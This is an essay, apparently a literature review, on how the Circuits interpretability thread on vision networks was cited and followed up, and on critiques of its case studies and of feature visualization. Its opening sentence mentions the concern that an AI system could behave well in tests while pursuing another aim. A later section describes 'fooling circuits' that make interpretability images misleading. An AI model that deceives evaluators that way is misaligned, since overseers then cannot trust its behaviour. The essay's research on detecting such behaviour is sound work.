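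Many of the forum's readers cared about the thread because they feared that a future AI system could behave well in tests while pursuing some other aim, and looking inside the network seemed a possible way to find out. A researcher trying to improve an image classifier had no such reason to learn how it detects curves. The forum discussion was therefore quick and often thoughtful, but it came from people who already had a use for the results, and none of it counts as a citation in OpenAlex.

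The thread also drew interest outside that community. Dynamically Typed's 2020 item *Distill* recommended the article as a "fascinating read" and raised the question of how the findings would look in binarized networks, whose weights can take only two values. The online materials for a Princeton course, NEU-PSY 502, also include a copy of Olah and colleagues' article. The course code suggests an audience in neuroscience and psychology, where examining single neurons needs less justification than in machine learning.

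### What a citation can mean

Papers that cite the thread vary in how much they use it. A background citation mentions the thread, but the paper's own work does not depend on it. Method adoption means using a tool or concept from the thread, or one it popularized, without analysing circuits. A direct follow-up identifies, tests or explains connections between features inside a vision network. Asking what would be left of the paper if the thread had never existed helps to tell these uses apart.

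*Curve Circuits*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's review, and Gorton's 2024 study of missing curve detectors illustrate different kinds of citation. Because these are only three works, and they were chosen deliberately, they don't show how common each kind is.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the 2020 work when they write that mechanistic interpretability "was first brought up in the context of interpreting vision models", and again when they give the curve detector as an example of a feature. These are background citations. Removing them would cut some history and a convenient example, but would hardly change the review's literature search or its explanations of later methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also use "circuit" as a category in their classification of methods, which is arguably adopting a concept. It isn't counted here as method adoption because they don't use the concept to analyse a network,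 and counting every paper that defines a borrowed term would make the category too broad to be useful.

Gorton's paper is harder to classify. It returns to the thread's network and best-known neurons, and it depends heavily on the earlier work. Its main findings concern features, and Gorton did not set out to explain the weights that connect them. Under the definitions above, the paper counts as method adoption, though it continues the thread's project more closely than many papers on circuits in other kinds of networks. Anyone counting direct follow-ups should also mention papers that narrowly miss the definition, as this one does.

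A fair count of the thread's reception has to leave out citations by its authors, because a team continuing its own project is not evidence that anyone else found it worth continuing. In *Curve Circuits*, for example, Cammarata and colleagues explained the weights behind the curve detectors, following up on a question from their earlier article on those neurons. The paper would be a model example of a direct follow-up if an outside group had written it.

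### Classifying citations on a larger scale

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, show how someone could do this for hundreds of papers. They asked whether research on interpretability and analysis had influenced natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They started with all papers from the two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, then used Semantic Scholar to collect the works those papers cited and the works that cited them, 185,384 papers in all.

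Semantic Scholar labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results, and marks some as highly influential. These labels could give a first impression of the thread's reception, but they don't match the three categories above. For example, the methods label could cover both a paper that borrows feature visualization to illustrate a new classifier and a paper that traces a circuit through five layers, so someone would still have to read the papers to separate them.

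Mosbach and colleagues found that in 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Interpretability papers received more citations from outside the field than from within it. The researchers used an automatic classifier to assign most papers to a research area. It was right for 78.1% of papers in one additional test set and 87.8% in another, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

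They also surveyed 138 people who worked in language processing, 61% of whom did not do interpretability research. Among those who didn't, 60% said that interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. A reader might be influenced in either way without citing the work that influenced them. The respondents volunteered after seeing advertisements on social media, mailing lists and the authors' own networks, which probably attracted people already interested in interpretability.

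Mosbach and colleagues got more mixed results when they annotated 556 papers by hand. They found many new methods that grew out of interpretability findings. The most influential papers outside interpretability also cited such findings, but were not driven by them. Most survey respondents thought that progress in the field would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability research.

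If vision is similar, a large share of the thread's citations could come from papers that would have turned out much the same without it. But Mosbach and colleagues studied only language conferences, and the main ones had an interpretability track from 2020. A comparable study of the thread would collect the citations to its ten DOIs, remove duplicates and self-citations, and group the rest by venue and subject. Someone would then need to read a random sample of the citing passages from each group, because many vision researchers could have cited the thread even if few examined circuits.

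## Which vision papers carried on the analysis of circuits?

Several groups outside the Circuits team have analysed connections between features in vision networks, but few of their papers have appeared at the main vision conferences. The first clear example there came in 2024, three years after the thread ended.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), a preprint by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez of Harvard's psychology department, was one of the first direct follow-ups to the Circuits thread. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues automated the search for circuits and tried their method on one that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. They had presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, though the preprint's first page names the conference itself.

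Two papers appeared at main vision conferences. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, CVPR 2024) mapped connections between concepts across the layers of several networks. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, ICCV 2025) traced separate circuits for the different things in a single photograph. The most recent paper, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, preprint, April 2026), looked for circuits in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. No author of these five papers wrote for the thread, so all five show outside interest.

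| Work | Date and venue | Networks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | 2022, preprint | AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 | A small share of the connections can reproduce some features closely |
| Rajaram and colleagues | 2023, NeurIPS workshop | InceptionV1, CLIP | An algorithm recovers the thread's car circuit |
| Kowal and colleagues | 2024, CVPR | Six, including InceptionV1 | Networks use many concepts in early layers and about two in the last |
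| Kwon and colleagues | 2025, ICCV | Convolutional networks and transformers | One photograph can activate more than a dozen circuits |
| Żukowska and colleagues | 2026, preprint | ViT-B, OpenCLIP | A small share of a transformer's connections can preserve its recognition of a class |

This list comes from looking up candidate titles and following references in later papers, not from going through each conference's full proceedings. It can show that there was some follow-up work, but not exactly how little. A keyword search would also miss papers, because researchers have used "circuit", "subnetwork", "pathway" and "connectome" for similar things.

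### Choosing which connections to keep

Olah and colleagues explained a car detector in InceptionV1 by its connections to three earlier neurons, which respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Their diagram leaves out the detector's many other incoming connections. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to know what justified leaving these out, and how well the detector would work with only the connections in the diagram. They also pointed out that the explanation goes back only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network detects a wheel.

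Hamblin and colleagues approached this as a pruning problem. Engineers prune a network by deleting parts of it to save computing power, and then usually train it a little more to repair the damage. Hamblin and colleagues skipped the extra training, so whatever remained had already been in the original network. They deleted kernels, the small grids of weights from one neuron to another that appear throughout the thread's diagrams.

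To decide which kernels to keep for a feature f, they gave each kernel a score:

S = (1/HW) Σ |a(h,w) · ∂f/∂a(h,w)|

Here a(h,w) is the kernel's output at one position on a grid of height H and width W. The derivative ∂f/∂a(h,w) measures how much the feature would change if that output changed slightly. A kernel scores highly if it has a large output at positions where the feature is sensitive to it. Because the score uses an absolute value, a kernel that inhibits the feature can score as highly as one that excites it. Hamblin and colleagues summed each kernel's scores over many images, kept the highest-scoring kernels and deleted the rest.

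The pruning experiments used 60 randomly chosen neurons in each network and 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category. The main measure was the correlation between a neuron's activations before and after pruning. Three scores that used derivatives to choose which kernels to keep did about equally well, and all preserved the features better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. This matters for reading circuit diagrams, because the size of a weight is the easiest thing to see in one.

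Features varied widely in how many connections they needed. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer connections, all 896 features in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of their kernels were removed. When more were removed, some features deteriorated quickly, while others held up with only one kernel in a thousand left.

Hamblin and colleagues approximated one AlexNet neuron with 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading up to it, few enough to draw the whole circuit back to the pixels. The diagram suggests that the neuron mainly checks for a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its feature visualization looks much more complicated. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so most neurons are probably harder to simplify. But the example shows that a feature visualization can give the wrong impression of what a neuron computes.

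### The car circuit by hand and by algorithm

The car detector also provides the best comparison between a circuit that people read from the weights and one that an algorithm extracted. Olah and colleagues started with a neuron in layer mixed4c whose feature visualization showed cars. They then looked at the neurons in the previous layer, mixed4b, that had the largest weights into that neuron, and recognised three as detectors for car parts.

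Rajaram and colleagues started with photographs instead of a neuron. They gave InceptionV1 100 images of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. For every neuron m in one layer and n in the next, they calculated a score they called cross-layer attribution:

A(m,n) = |aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

The first factor, |aₘ|, is how active the earlier neuron is. The second is how much the overall strength of the later neuron's response, ‖aₙ‖, would change with a small change in the earlier neuron. The researchers averaged the scores over all the images and built the circuit in three steps:

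1. In the first layer, select the k neurons with the highest total scores to the next layer. For cars, k was 5.
2. In each later layer, select the k neurons with the highest total scores from the neurons already selected in the layer before.
3. Go back and forth through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

The algorithm found all four neurons in the original circuit, along with other car-related neurons in each of the three layers it covered. This is unlikely to be luck. Three of the four neurons are in mixed4b, which has at least 491 neurons because one of the three is number 491. Five neurons picked at random from that layer would include all three only about once in two million tries. But any method that favours neurons active on photographs of cars would do far better than chance, so the match is reassuring, though not a hard test of the algorithm.

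The weights show that the car detector responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Cross-layer attribution reduces each pair of neurons to one number, so the automatic circuit shows that wheels matter to the car detector but not where they should be.

Weights are the same for every image, so they can't show which connections the network uses on a particular kind of picture. A large weight contributes nothing if the earlier neuron is inactive. The algorithm takes this into account, which makes it better at finding the neurons that matter for photographs of cars. But its result depends on the photographs, so a connection that keeps the car detector from responding to dogs might never appear.

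Inhibition is a bigger problem. If one neuron suppresses another, the derivative is negative and so is the score. The algorithm keeps the neurons with the highest scores, so it will tend to leave out inhibitory ones. In the thread's account of curve detectors, inhibition from the opposite orientation was half of the explanation. Automating that analysis with cross-layer attribution could produce a circuit that looks tidy but omits this inhibition.

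The method also returns the same number of neurons in every layer, regardless of how many belong to the circuit. Rajaram and colleagues named this as its main limitation.

### Removing a circuit to see what changes

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Listing the neurons in a circuit is observation, whether a person or an algorithm does it. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network depends on the circuit.

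Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish. Each image contains two photographs side by side on a plain background, and its category names both, for example "tabby-pajama". They trained InceptionV1 on 20 such combinations, made from ten ImageNet categories, so they knew in advance which intermediate concepts would be useful. Then they looked for each concept's circuit and cut it by setting the neurons in its first layer to zero, while restoring the neurons outside the circuit in the next layer to their normal values.

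Removing a concept's circuit sharply reduced accuracy on the combinations that included the concept and left accuracy on the others intact. Without the sports car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every combination with a loafer when shown a sports car next to a loafer. It could apparently still recognize the loafer but not the car, which is good evidence that the circuit was specific to cars.

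Cutting the same number of neurons had almost no effect when they were chosen at random or by largest weight. The researchers presented choosing by weight as the thread's approach, which is a little unfair to Olah and colleagues, who also studied what each neuron responded to before calling something a circuit. The experiment shows that weight size is a poor rule for choosing neurons automatically, which agrees with the pruning results from Hamblin and colleagues. It doesn't show that the thread's car circuit was wrong, particularly since the algorithm had recovered it.

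In a more practical experiment, which went beyond what the thread had attempted, Rajaram and colleagues used a circuit to correct errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can mistake an apple for an iPod if someone attaches a note saying "iPod" to it. When shown pictures of red and green traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them, CLIP named the right colour only 3% of the time. The researchers found a circuit that responded to the text, and removing that circuit raised accuracy to 87%. Guessing would give about 50%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes before arriving at this result, and the test was small and used one kind of image, so the method might do worse on other images.

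### Separating the meanings of a polysemantic neuron

Pruning also lets researchers test the thread's claim that a polysemantic neuron carries several distinct features, a claim that had rested on a few examples. The cats and cars that activate such a neuron might instead share a visual property that people haven't noticed, in which case the neuron has a single meaning.

Hamblin and colleagues found a way to test whether a neuron that responds to two kinds of image detects a hidden property they share or two separate features. One AlexNet neuron responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers pruned the network twice, keeping only what the neuron needed to respond to terriers the first time and to cylinders the second. If the two kinds of image shared a hidden property, the circuit for one should also work for the other.

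As the researchers deleted more kernels from the terrier and cylinder circuits, each circuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where networks detect edges and simple patterns, but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers pruned for two random groups that each mixed terriers and cylinders, and the resulting circuits did not separate. The researchers also repeated the analysis on a neuron that responds to monkey faces and written text.

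This is some of the best outside evidence for the thread's account of polysemantic neurons, but the researchers selected neurons whose most strongly activating images fell into clear groups, so they can't say how common such neurons are. PURE, which Dreyer and colleagues presented at a 2024 CVPR workshop, uses circuits to split polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

The pruning method can also find separate circuits behind a neuron with one meaning. Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet neuron that responds to concentric circles by showing it arcs of different sizes and orientations. The circuits for two orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels, but one circuit could handle arcs of many sizes. Corners inhibited the neuron, again through separate circuits for different angles. This resembles what Cammarata and colleagues had described for curves in InceptionV1. It is encouraging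 that another group found something comparable in another network, though one neuron is a weak test of universality.

### Several circuits for one photograph

Kwon and colleagues thought a single circuit for a whole set of images was too coarse. A photograph of a scoreboard also contains sky and flags, and a network might process each separately. So they designed a method that looks for all the circuits a single image activates.

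The starting points are neurons that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, ranking in the top 1% of their activations across all images. From each one, the method looks for connections to neurons in the next layer, and a connection has to pass two tests. For the first, the researchers switch off the earlier neuron c and measure how far the activation aᵢ of each later neuron falls:

dᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − aᵢ without c)

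Sᵢ = dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ

The second line turns the drop into a share of the total drop across the layer. A connection passes if its share is exceptionally large compared with the others. The second test compares the images that activate the two neurons most strongly:

overlap = (top images the two neurons share) / (top images of the earlier neuron)

To pass, a connection must have a value higher than the layer's average. The method then repeats from each neuron it has added until no connection passes. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, it produced 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard. The researchers interpreted three of them as sky, flags and a clock.

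Both tests affect what kind of circuit the method can find. The max function discards all inhibition. The overlap test favours features that stay much the same from one layer to the next over features that combine into something new. For example, if a wheel detector responds most strongly to close-ups of bicycles, its connection to a car detector could fail the test even if the car detector relies on the wheel detector. Requiring only above-average overlap makes this less likely.

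Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by deleting all the neurons in them and recording the network's score for the image, averaged over 100 photographs. In ResNet50, the score fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Deleting the same number of neurons at random lowered it only to 15.7, and deleting neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. The effect was smaller in MobileNetV3, a compact network for phones, where deleting the circuits lowered the score from 17.3 to 13.0 and deleting neurons at random lowered it to 15.0.

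These numbers show that the selected neurons matter, but they are weak evidence about the connections between them. The method starts with neurons that respond strongly to the photograph, and deleting them is likely to do damage whether or not anyone has traced their connections. Comparing with other highly active neurons would have been fairer. Rajaram and colleagues made that comparison for their own method and found that their circuits still had a much greater effect.

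In a second test, Kwon and colleagues removed the connections in the last block of ResNet50 in order of strength, and removing the strongest ones hurt performance. They reported that the method of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better on this test, but argued that their own was still more informative because it separates the concepts in an image.

They also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On average, participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5 and the diversity of the concepts at 4.0. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. Such ratings show that a circuit makes sense to people, which is useful in an explanation, but a network could easily work in a way that makes less sense to them.

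In one example, ResNet50 had labelled a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, as did doubling the activity of a schipperke circuit. Someone repairing a classifier could use this kind of information.

### Concepts instead of neurons

If features spread across many neurons, a diagram of individual neurons may describe the network poorly. Kowal and colleagues moved further from the thread's methods by grouping image regions with similar internal representations and treating the centre of each group as a concept. This can produce concepts such as "wheel", "asphalt" or "green leaves" without anyone listing them in advance.

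To connect an earlier concept with a later one, they adapted TCAV, a method that estimates how much a concept influences a network's final answer. They first find the direction in the earlier layer that separates examples of the earlier concept from random images. Then they take image regions belonging to the later concept and calculate whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer closer to the later concept. The strength of the connection is the proportion of regions where it would:

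e = (regions where the step helps) / (all regions tested)

A value of 1 means that the earlier concept always helps, though perhaps only slightly, so the number measures consistency more than size. Kowal and colleagues checked that concepts with stronger paths to a category also tended to produce higher scores for it. Suppressing the concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions.

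Their paper, published at a main vision conference, includes a diagram for the category "jay" in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network that the Circuits thread studied. In the diagram, bird parts, tree branches and leaves in a middle layer feed into separate bird and background concepts near the end, where the network also distinguishes blue jays from other jays. The paper's analysis does not involve reading the network's weights.

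The method needs no manual labelling, so the researchers could compare networks on a scale that would have taken the Circuits team years to reach. Across 50 randomly chosen categories, the networks had many weakly connected concepts in early layers and about two in the last, usually the object and its background. Transformers had more varied connection strengths in the last layer than convolutional networks did. A diagram of four layers took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a diagram of every layer took 36 hours.

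These are general findings, which the thread seldom offered, but they are less detailed. The diagrams can show that wheels and asphalt contribute to a concept of "wheel on the road", but not the calculation that combines them. Cammarata and colleagues worked out that kind of calculation for curves.

### Circuits in vision transformers

The 2026 work draws as much on language model research as on the thread. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, which removes connections from a language model one at a time and keeps only those that noticeably affect its output. Żukowska and colleagues adapted this approach to images.

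ACDC compares a normal input with a corrupted one. When the input is a sentence, researchers can remove the important information by replacing a word. A zebra in an image covers many patches, and painting it black would create a strange picture that might confuse the network for reasons other than the missing zebra. Żukowska and colleagues instead used images in which one program had cut out the object and another had filled the gap with plausible background.

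They then ran the model on both versions. For a component v that receives information from earlier components u, the input becomes

in(v) = Σ [i · r(u, original) + (1 − i) · r(u, corrupted)]

where r is what u sends, and i is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Connections inside the circuit carry information about the zebra, and the rest carry only background. If removing a connection makes little difference to the score for "zebra", the algorithm leaves it out for good. The researchers finally measured how often the model still recognised zebras with only the remaining connections. Earlier tests of visual circuits had mostly deleted the circuit and looked for damage, so this is a stricter test of whether the circuit is enough by itself.

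Żukowska and colleagues reported that their technique found circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They applied it to ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They also found circuits behind CLIP's mistakes with misleading text, and weakened those circuits to correct the answers.

They thought earlier vision research had found which neurons matter but not how information travels between them. This describes several of the automatic methods fairly well, but not *Curve Circuits*, which is largely about the weights between neurons. Under the thread's definition, a circuit connects features that people can understand. The components of their own circuits are attention heads, which move information between patches, and blocks of neurons that process each patch. Knowing that one block sends information to another doesn't reveal what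 the information is about, so this work is a direct follow-up only in a loose sense.

Another problem is that an automatic method may return a different circuit if someone changes the example images, which makes the circuit hard to believe. *Certified Circuits*, also from 2026, addresses this. According to Żukowska and colleagues, it guarantees that a neuron's place in a circuit will not change under a limited number of edits to the dataset. A stable circuit can still be wrong. The paper cites Rajaram and colleagues along with research on language models.

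As this research grows, its connection to the thread is becoming less direct. *EXP-CAM* (2025), a preprint on circuit discovery in image classifiers, credits ACDC with automating the search for circuits and Rajaram and colleagues with extending it to vision. It mentions the earlier manual studies only in a single sentence about how poorly they scale. Some researchers may now be continuing the thread's work without having read the thread.

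### How rare follow-up was at vision conferences

Almost no vision papers appear to have carried on the analysis of circuits from 2020 to 2023. The closest papers at CVPR stopped short of analysing connections between features. In 2021 Khakzar and colleagues studied "critical pathways", the parts of a network that matter for a given response. Hamblin and colleagues grouped this work with methods that find a subnetwork for each category. Wang, Hu and Su had released a preprint on such subnetworks in 2019, before the thread began. In 2022 HINT identified groups of neurons that together represent a concept, but only within a single layer. In 2023 CRAFT traced concepts back to simpler ones in earlier layers, but Kowal and colleagues noted that it didn't measure how much each simpler concept contributed.

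The claim has been weaker since 2024, when Kowal and colleagues published at CVPR. *Granular Concept Circuits* appeared at ICCV in 2025, and CVPR held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision that year, which suggests that enough people were working on the subject to fill one. Two main-conference papers are still very few when CVPR alone accepts thousands a year. A full search of the proceedings would probably find some more, but not enough to change that impression.

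Researchers working on the subject described it as neglected. Kowal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the hierarchical representations inside networks were "under-researched". A year later Kwon and colleagues called the use of mechanistic interpretability in vision "limited", in contrast to the extensive work on language models. Researchers have a reason to emphasise gaps that their own papers fill, but these claims would have been hard to make if many others had been working on the subject.

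General machine learning venues hosted somewhat more of this work than their main programmes suggest. Rajaram and colleagues presented their method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and by 2025 the main NeurIPS conference had also published work on circuits in vision transformers. Hamblin and colleagues had already automated the search for circuits in their 2022 preprint. A count limited to CVPR, ICCV and ECCV would therefore leave out the first follow-ups and some of the closest ones.

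CVPR and ICCV don't publish their reviews, so outsiders can't see what reviewers wanted from the two accepted papers or how many similar papers, if any, they rejected. Both accepted papers included experiments on several networks, numerical comparisons with a baseline and an example of diagnosing a classifier's mistake. The thread's case studies had little of this, but a vision researcher planning to submit a circuit paper could reasonably conclude that it was necessary for acceptance.

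Some kinds of follow-up were rarer than others. Among these papers, only Hamblin and colleagues' preprint drew circuits as the thread did, with kernels as the connections. The two papers at vision conferences measured how features influence one another but did not examine the weights that produce this influence, so neither used the thread's most distinctive method, which was to explain visual features by reading the weights behind them.

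## Why did researchers doubt findings built on case studies?

The Circuits thread based much of its case on examples, including ten curve detectors, a car detector and a circuit for dog heads. Some researchers already distrusted such evidence when the thread began. Authors who choose their own examples may choose unusual ones, and a striking image can persuade readers of a claim that no one has tested. A neuron that clearly responds to curves might make little difference to the network's answers, or might exist only in the one network studied.

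Few critics aimed these objections at the thread itself. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues reported their experiments on single neurons in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), two years before the thread started. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos criticised saliency methods and single-neuron studies in general. They repeatedly cite a 2020 work by Olah and colleagues, most likely *Zoom In*, but always in a list with other papers, and they don't examine any of the circuits it describes. Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) and judged interpretability research at the time largely unproductive.

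The criticism closest to the thread came from experiments on feature visualization, one of the thread's main tools. Four papers, which all appeared at general machine learning conferences, tested whether the images this method produces inform or mislead people. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel co-wrote all four, so most of this evidence came from one group of collaborators. None of these critics repeated one of the thread's case studies and reached a different conclusion.

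### How typical the examples were

A case study involves choosing images to represent a neuron and neurons to represent a network. Leavitt and Morcos thought researchers who judge visualizations by eye could cherry-pick without meaning to, because nobody can inspect every neuron and every image. They compared the process to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are inclined to see. They also borrowed the idea of "researcher degrees of freedom" from psychology. Researchers make many small decisions, such as which observations to leave out, and each one can push the result toward what they expect. Räuker and colleagues similarly objected to papers that show a method only at its best.

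Leavitt and Morcos recommended showing where an example falls in the whole distribution. *Curve Detectors* does this for one neuron, 3b:379. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and stronger activations are exponentially rarer, so the images that excite it most are a tiny and unusual fraction. Cammarata and colleagues divided the range of activations into bands and took the same number of random images from each, so the roughly 800 images that Cammarata labelled included many that barely activated the neuron or that inhibited it.

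This mattered because many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly are clocks. Someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. The researchers checked by calculating how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the response:

contribution of neuron i = wᵢ · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the earlier neuron's output and wᵢ is its weight. The contributions plus a constant equal the neuron's total before the network sets negative values to zero. The researchers then generated an image from the contributions, which showed the clock's curved edge but not its other parts.

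The labelling experiment answered the worry about hand-picked images well, but it had its own weaknesses. Cammarata was an author and knew the hypothesis, even though he couldn't see the activations. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. When the neuron fired for an image he had labelled as having no curve, the team often found a faint curve in the contribution image and concluded that the neuron had detected it correctly. They called it "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases. They may well be right, but they were using a visualization to explain away labels that didn't fit, which is the sort of freedom Leavitt and Morcos had in mind. A few labellers from outside the team could easily have settled the question.

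The choice of neurons is harder to defend. Olah and colleagues based their view of the typical neuron on long experience, rather than drawing a random sample and reporting how many neurons they could explain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises a related concern, that the approach might work only for features people would have guessed in advance. The detectors it describes are good evidence against this, since the team had not expected such neurons to exist. However, the team selected this example after finding that they could explain it.

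The thread's catalogue of early neurons avoided this kind of selection by covering whole layers, though often briefly. No comparable catalogue covered the later layers, which contain most of the polysemantic neurons the team had described. Hamblin and colleagues later used randomly chosen neurons in their pruning experiments, so the method doesn't require hand-picked examples.

Other fields have found ways to limit selection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the situation in interpretability with psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for running many tests, and pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. A circuits researcher could pre-register a study by listing the neurons to examine and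 what each should respond to.

### Whether the pictures mislead people

Saliency methods gave critics a recent example of convincing pictures that revealed little about the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Leavitt and Morcos explained that people had found the maps convincing because edges stand out to human viewers, so a map that emphasises edges looks sensible even if it is unrelated to the network. They advised researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

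Feature visualization depends more directly on the network than those maps did, because a program changes an image to increase one neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues argued that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Their argument shows that the image can make the neuron fire, but not that ordinary photographs make it fire for the same reason.

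Leavitt and Morcos illustrated the gap with an example from Ferenc Huszár. Imagine a neuron that detects random noise, like the static on an old television. Its ideal image might be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. This is possible because of how distance works in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each of an image's n pixel values varies around grey with a standard deviation of 1. The image's distance from plain grey is then

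distance = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) ≈ √n

where each x is one pixel's difference from grey. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so nearly every noise image is about 388 units from grey. Yet plain grey is the single most probable image, because zero is the most probable value for each pixel. A neuron that responds to how probable an image is under this distribution would therefore respond most to an image that almost never occurs.

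*Curve Detectors* acknowledged this problem. It warned that a neuron could behave differently when it fires weakly, and said there is "no substitute" for looking at its responses to real images. There was good reason to use feature visualizations as well, because real images can leave it unclear what a neuron detects. In his slides for vision researchers, Olah considered a neuron that fires for photographs of dog heads. It could be detecting snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads, and the photographs can't easily separate these because they contain both. The feature visualization showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head, which favoured the interpretation that the neuron detects the whole head.

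In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (ICLR 2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much people learn from feature visualizations. They used InceptionV1, the network studied in the thread. Participants saw examples of what activated a neuron strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were feature visualizations and 92% of the time when they were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs.

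This result is fairly favorable to the thread, because 82% is far above chance and the thread also used natural photographs. It counts more against relying on feature visualization alone. But the task can't answer Olah's question about dog heads, because someone who thinks a neuron detects fur would usually pick the same photograph as someone who thinks it detects heads.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a neuron to activate. They covered part of a photograph with a square, in two different places, and asked people which square would change the neuron's activation more. For example, someone who knows that a neuron detects heads should expect covering the head to matter. People were right 60% of the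 time without any examples and 68% of the time with feature visualizations. Natural photographs and other alternatives gave between 66% and 67%. Feature visualizations therefore helped a little, but the researchers found no substantial advantage over the alternatives, even though causal understanding was the one area where feature visualizations were supposed to be better.

The participants had only a few images to work with. The Circuits authors had months and could also look at the weights, so they may have learned more from the same images. This defence works for the curve detectors, but less well for neurons the team understood "at a glance", because a glance at some images is close to what the participants had.

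Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues went further in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, published at ICML in 2024. They added "fooling circuits" to networks, which made a neuron's feature visualization show an arbitrary picture without changing how the neuron behaved on ordinary photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualizations very differently from photographs through much of the network, and they proved that feature visualization can't be reliable for networks in general without further assumptions about how those networks work.

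Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, so the fooling circuits show that feature visualizations can mislead, but not how likely that is. A researcher who used all of the thread's methods would also have a good chance of noticing a fooling circuit, because the feature visualization would not match the photographs and the added neurons would be visible in the weights. The comparison in unmodified networks is more troubling because, if a visualization activates a neuron by an unusual route through the earlier layers, it is weaker evidence about how the neuron responds to photographs, even when the picture looks right.

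### Whether interpretable neurons matter

A neuron can respond reliably to something without the network needing it. Morcos and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how much its performance suffers. They fixed neurons' outputs at zero in three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs, and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity, a measure of how strongly it favours one category:

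selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activity for the category that activates it most, and r is its average activity for all the others. A neuron with m = 3 and r = 1 scores 0.5. The score is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every category and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective neurons were no more important than the rest. In the digit network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or generating ideal images for single neurons, might be misleading. Olah and colleagues cited the paper as part of the sceptical literature.

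The finding is hard to apply to curve detectors. Curves appear on many objects, such as clocks, wheels and cups, so a curve detector would probably have low class selectivity however cleanly it detected curves. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, where general-purpose detectors for simple shapes tend to be. Removing one of those could harm many categories at once, which would produce the same correlation. Morcos and colleagues wrote that they had not measured selectivity for features, and that it was unclear whether their results would apply to it.

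Ablation is also limited because it removes neurons after a network has learned to use them, so it can't show whether the network could have managed without that kind of neuron from the start. Other neurons may also carry the same information and make up for the loss. Leavitt and Morcos had instead penalized class selectivity during training. They reported that networks didn't need it and sometimes performed better with less. This is stronger evidence than ablation, but it also concerns selectivity for categories rather than for features like curves.

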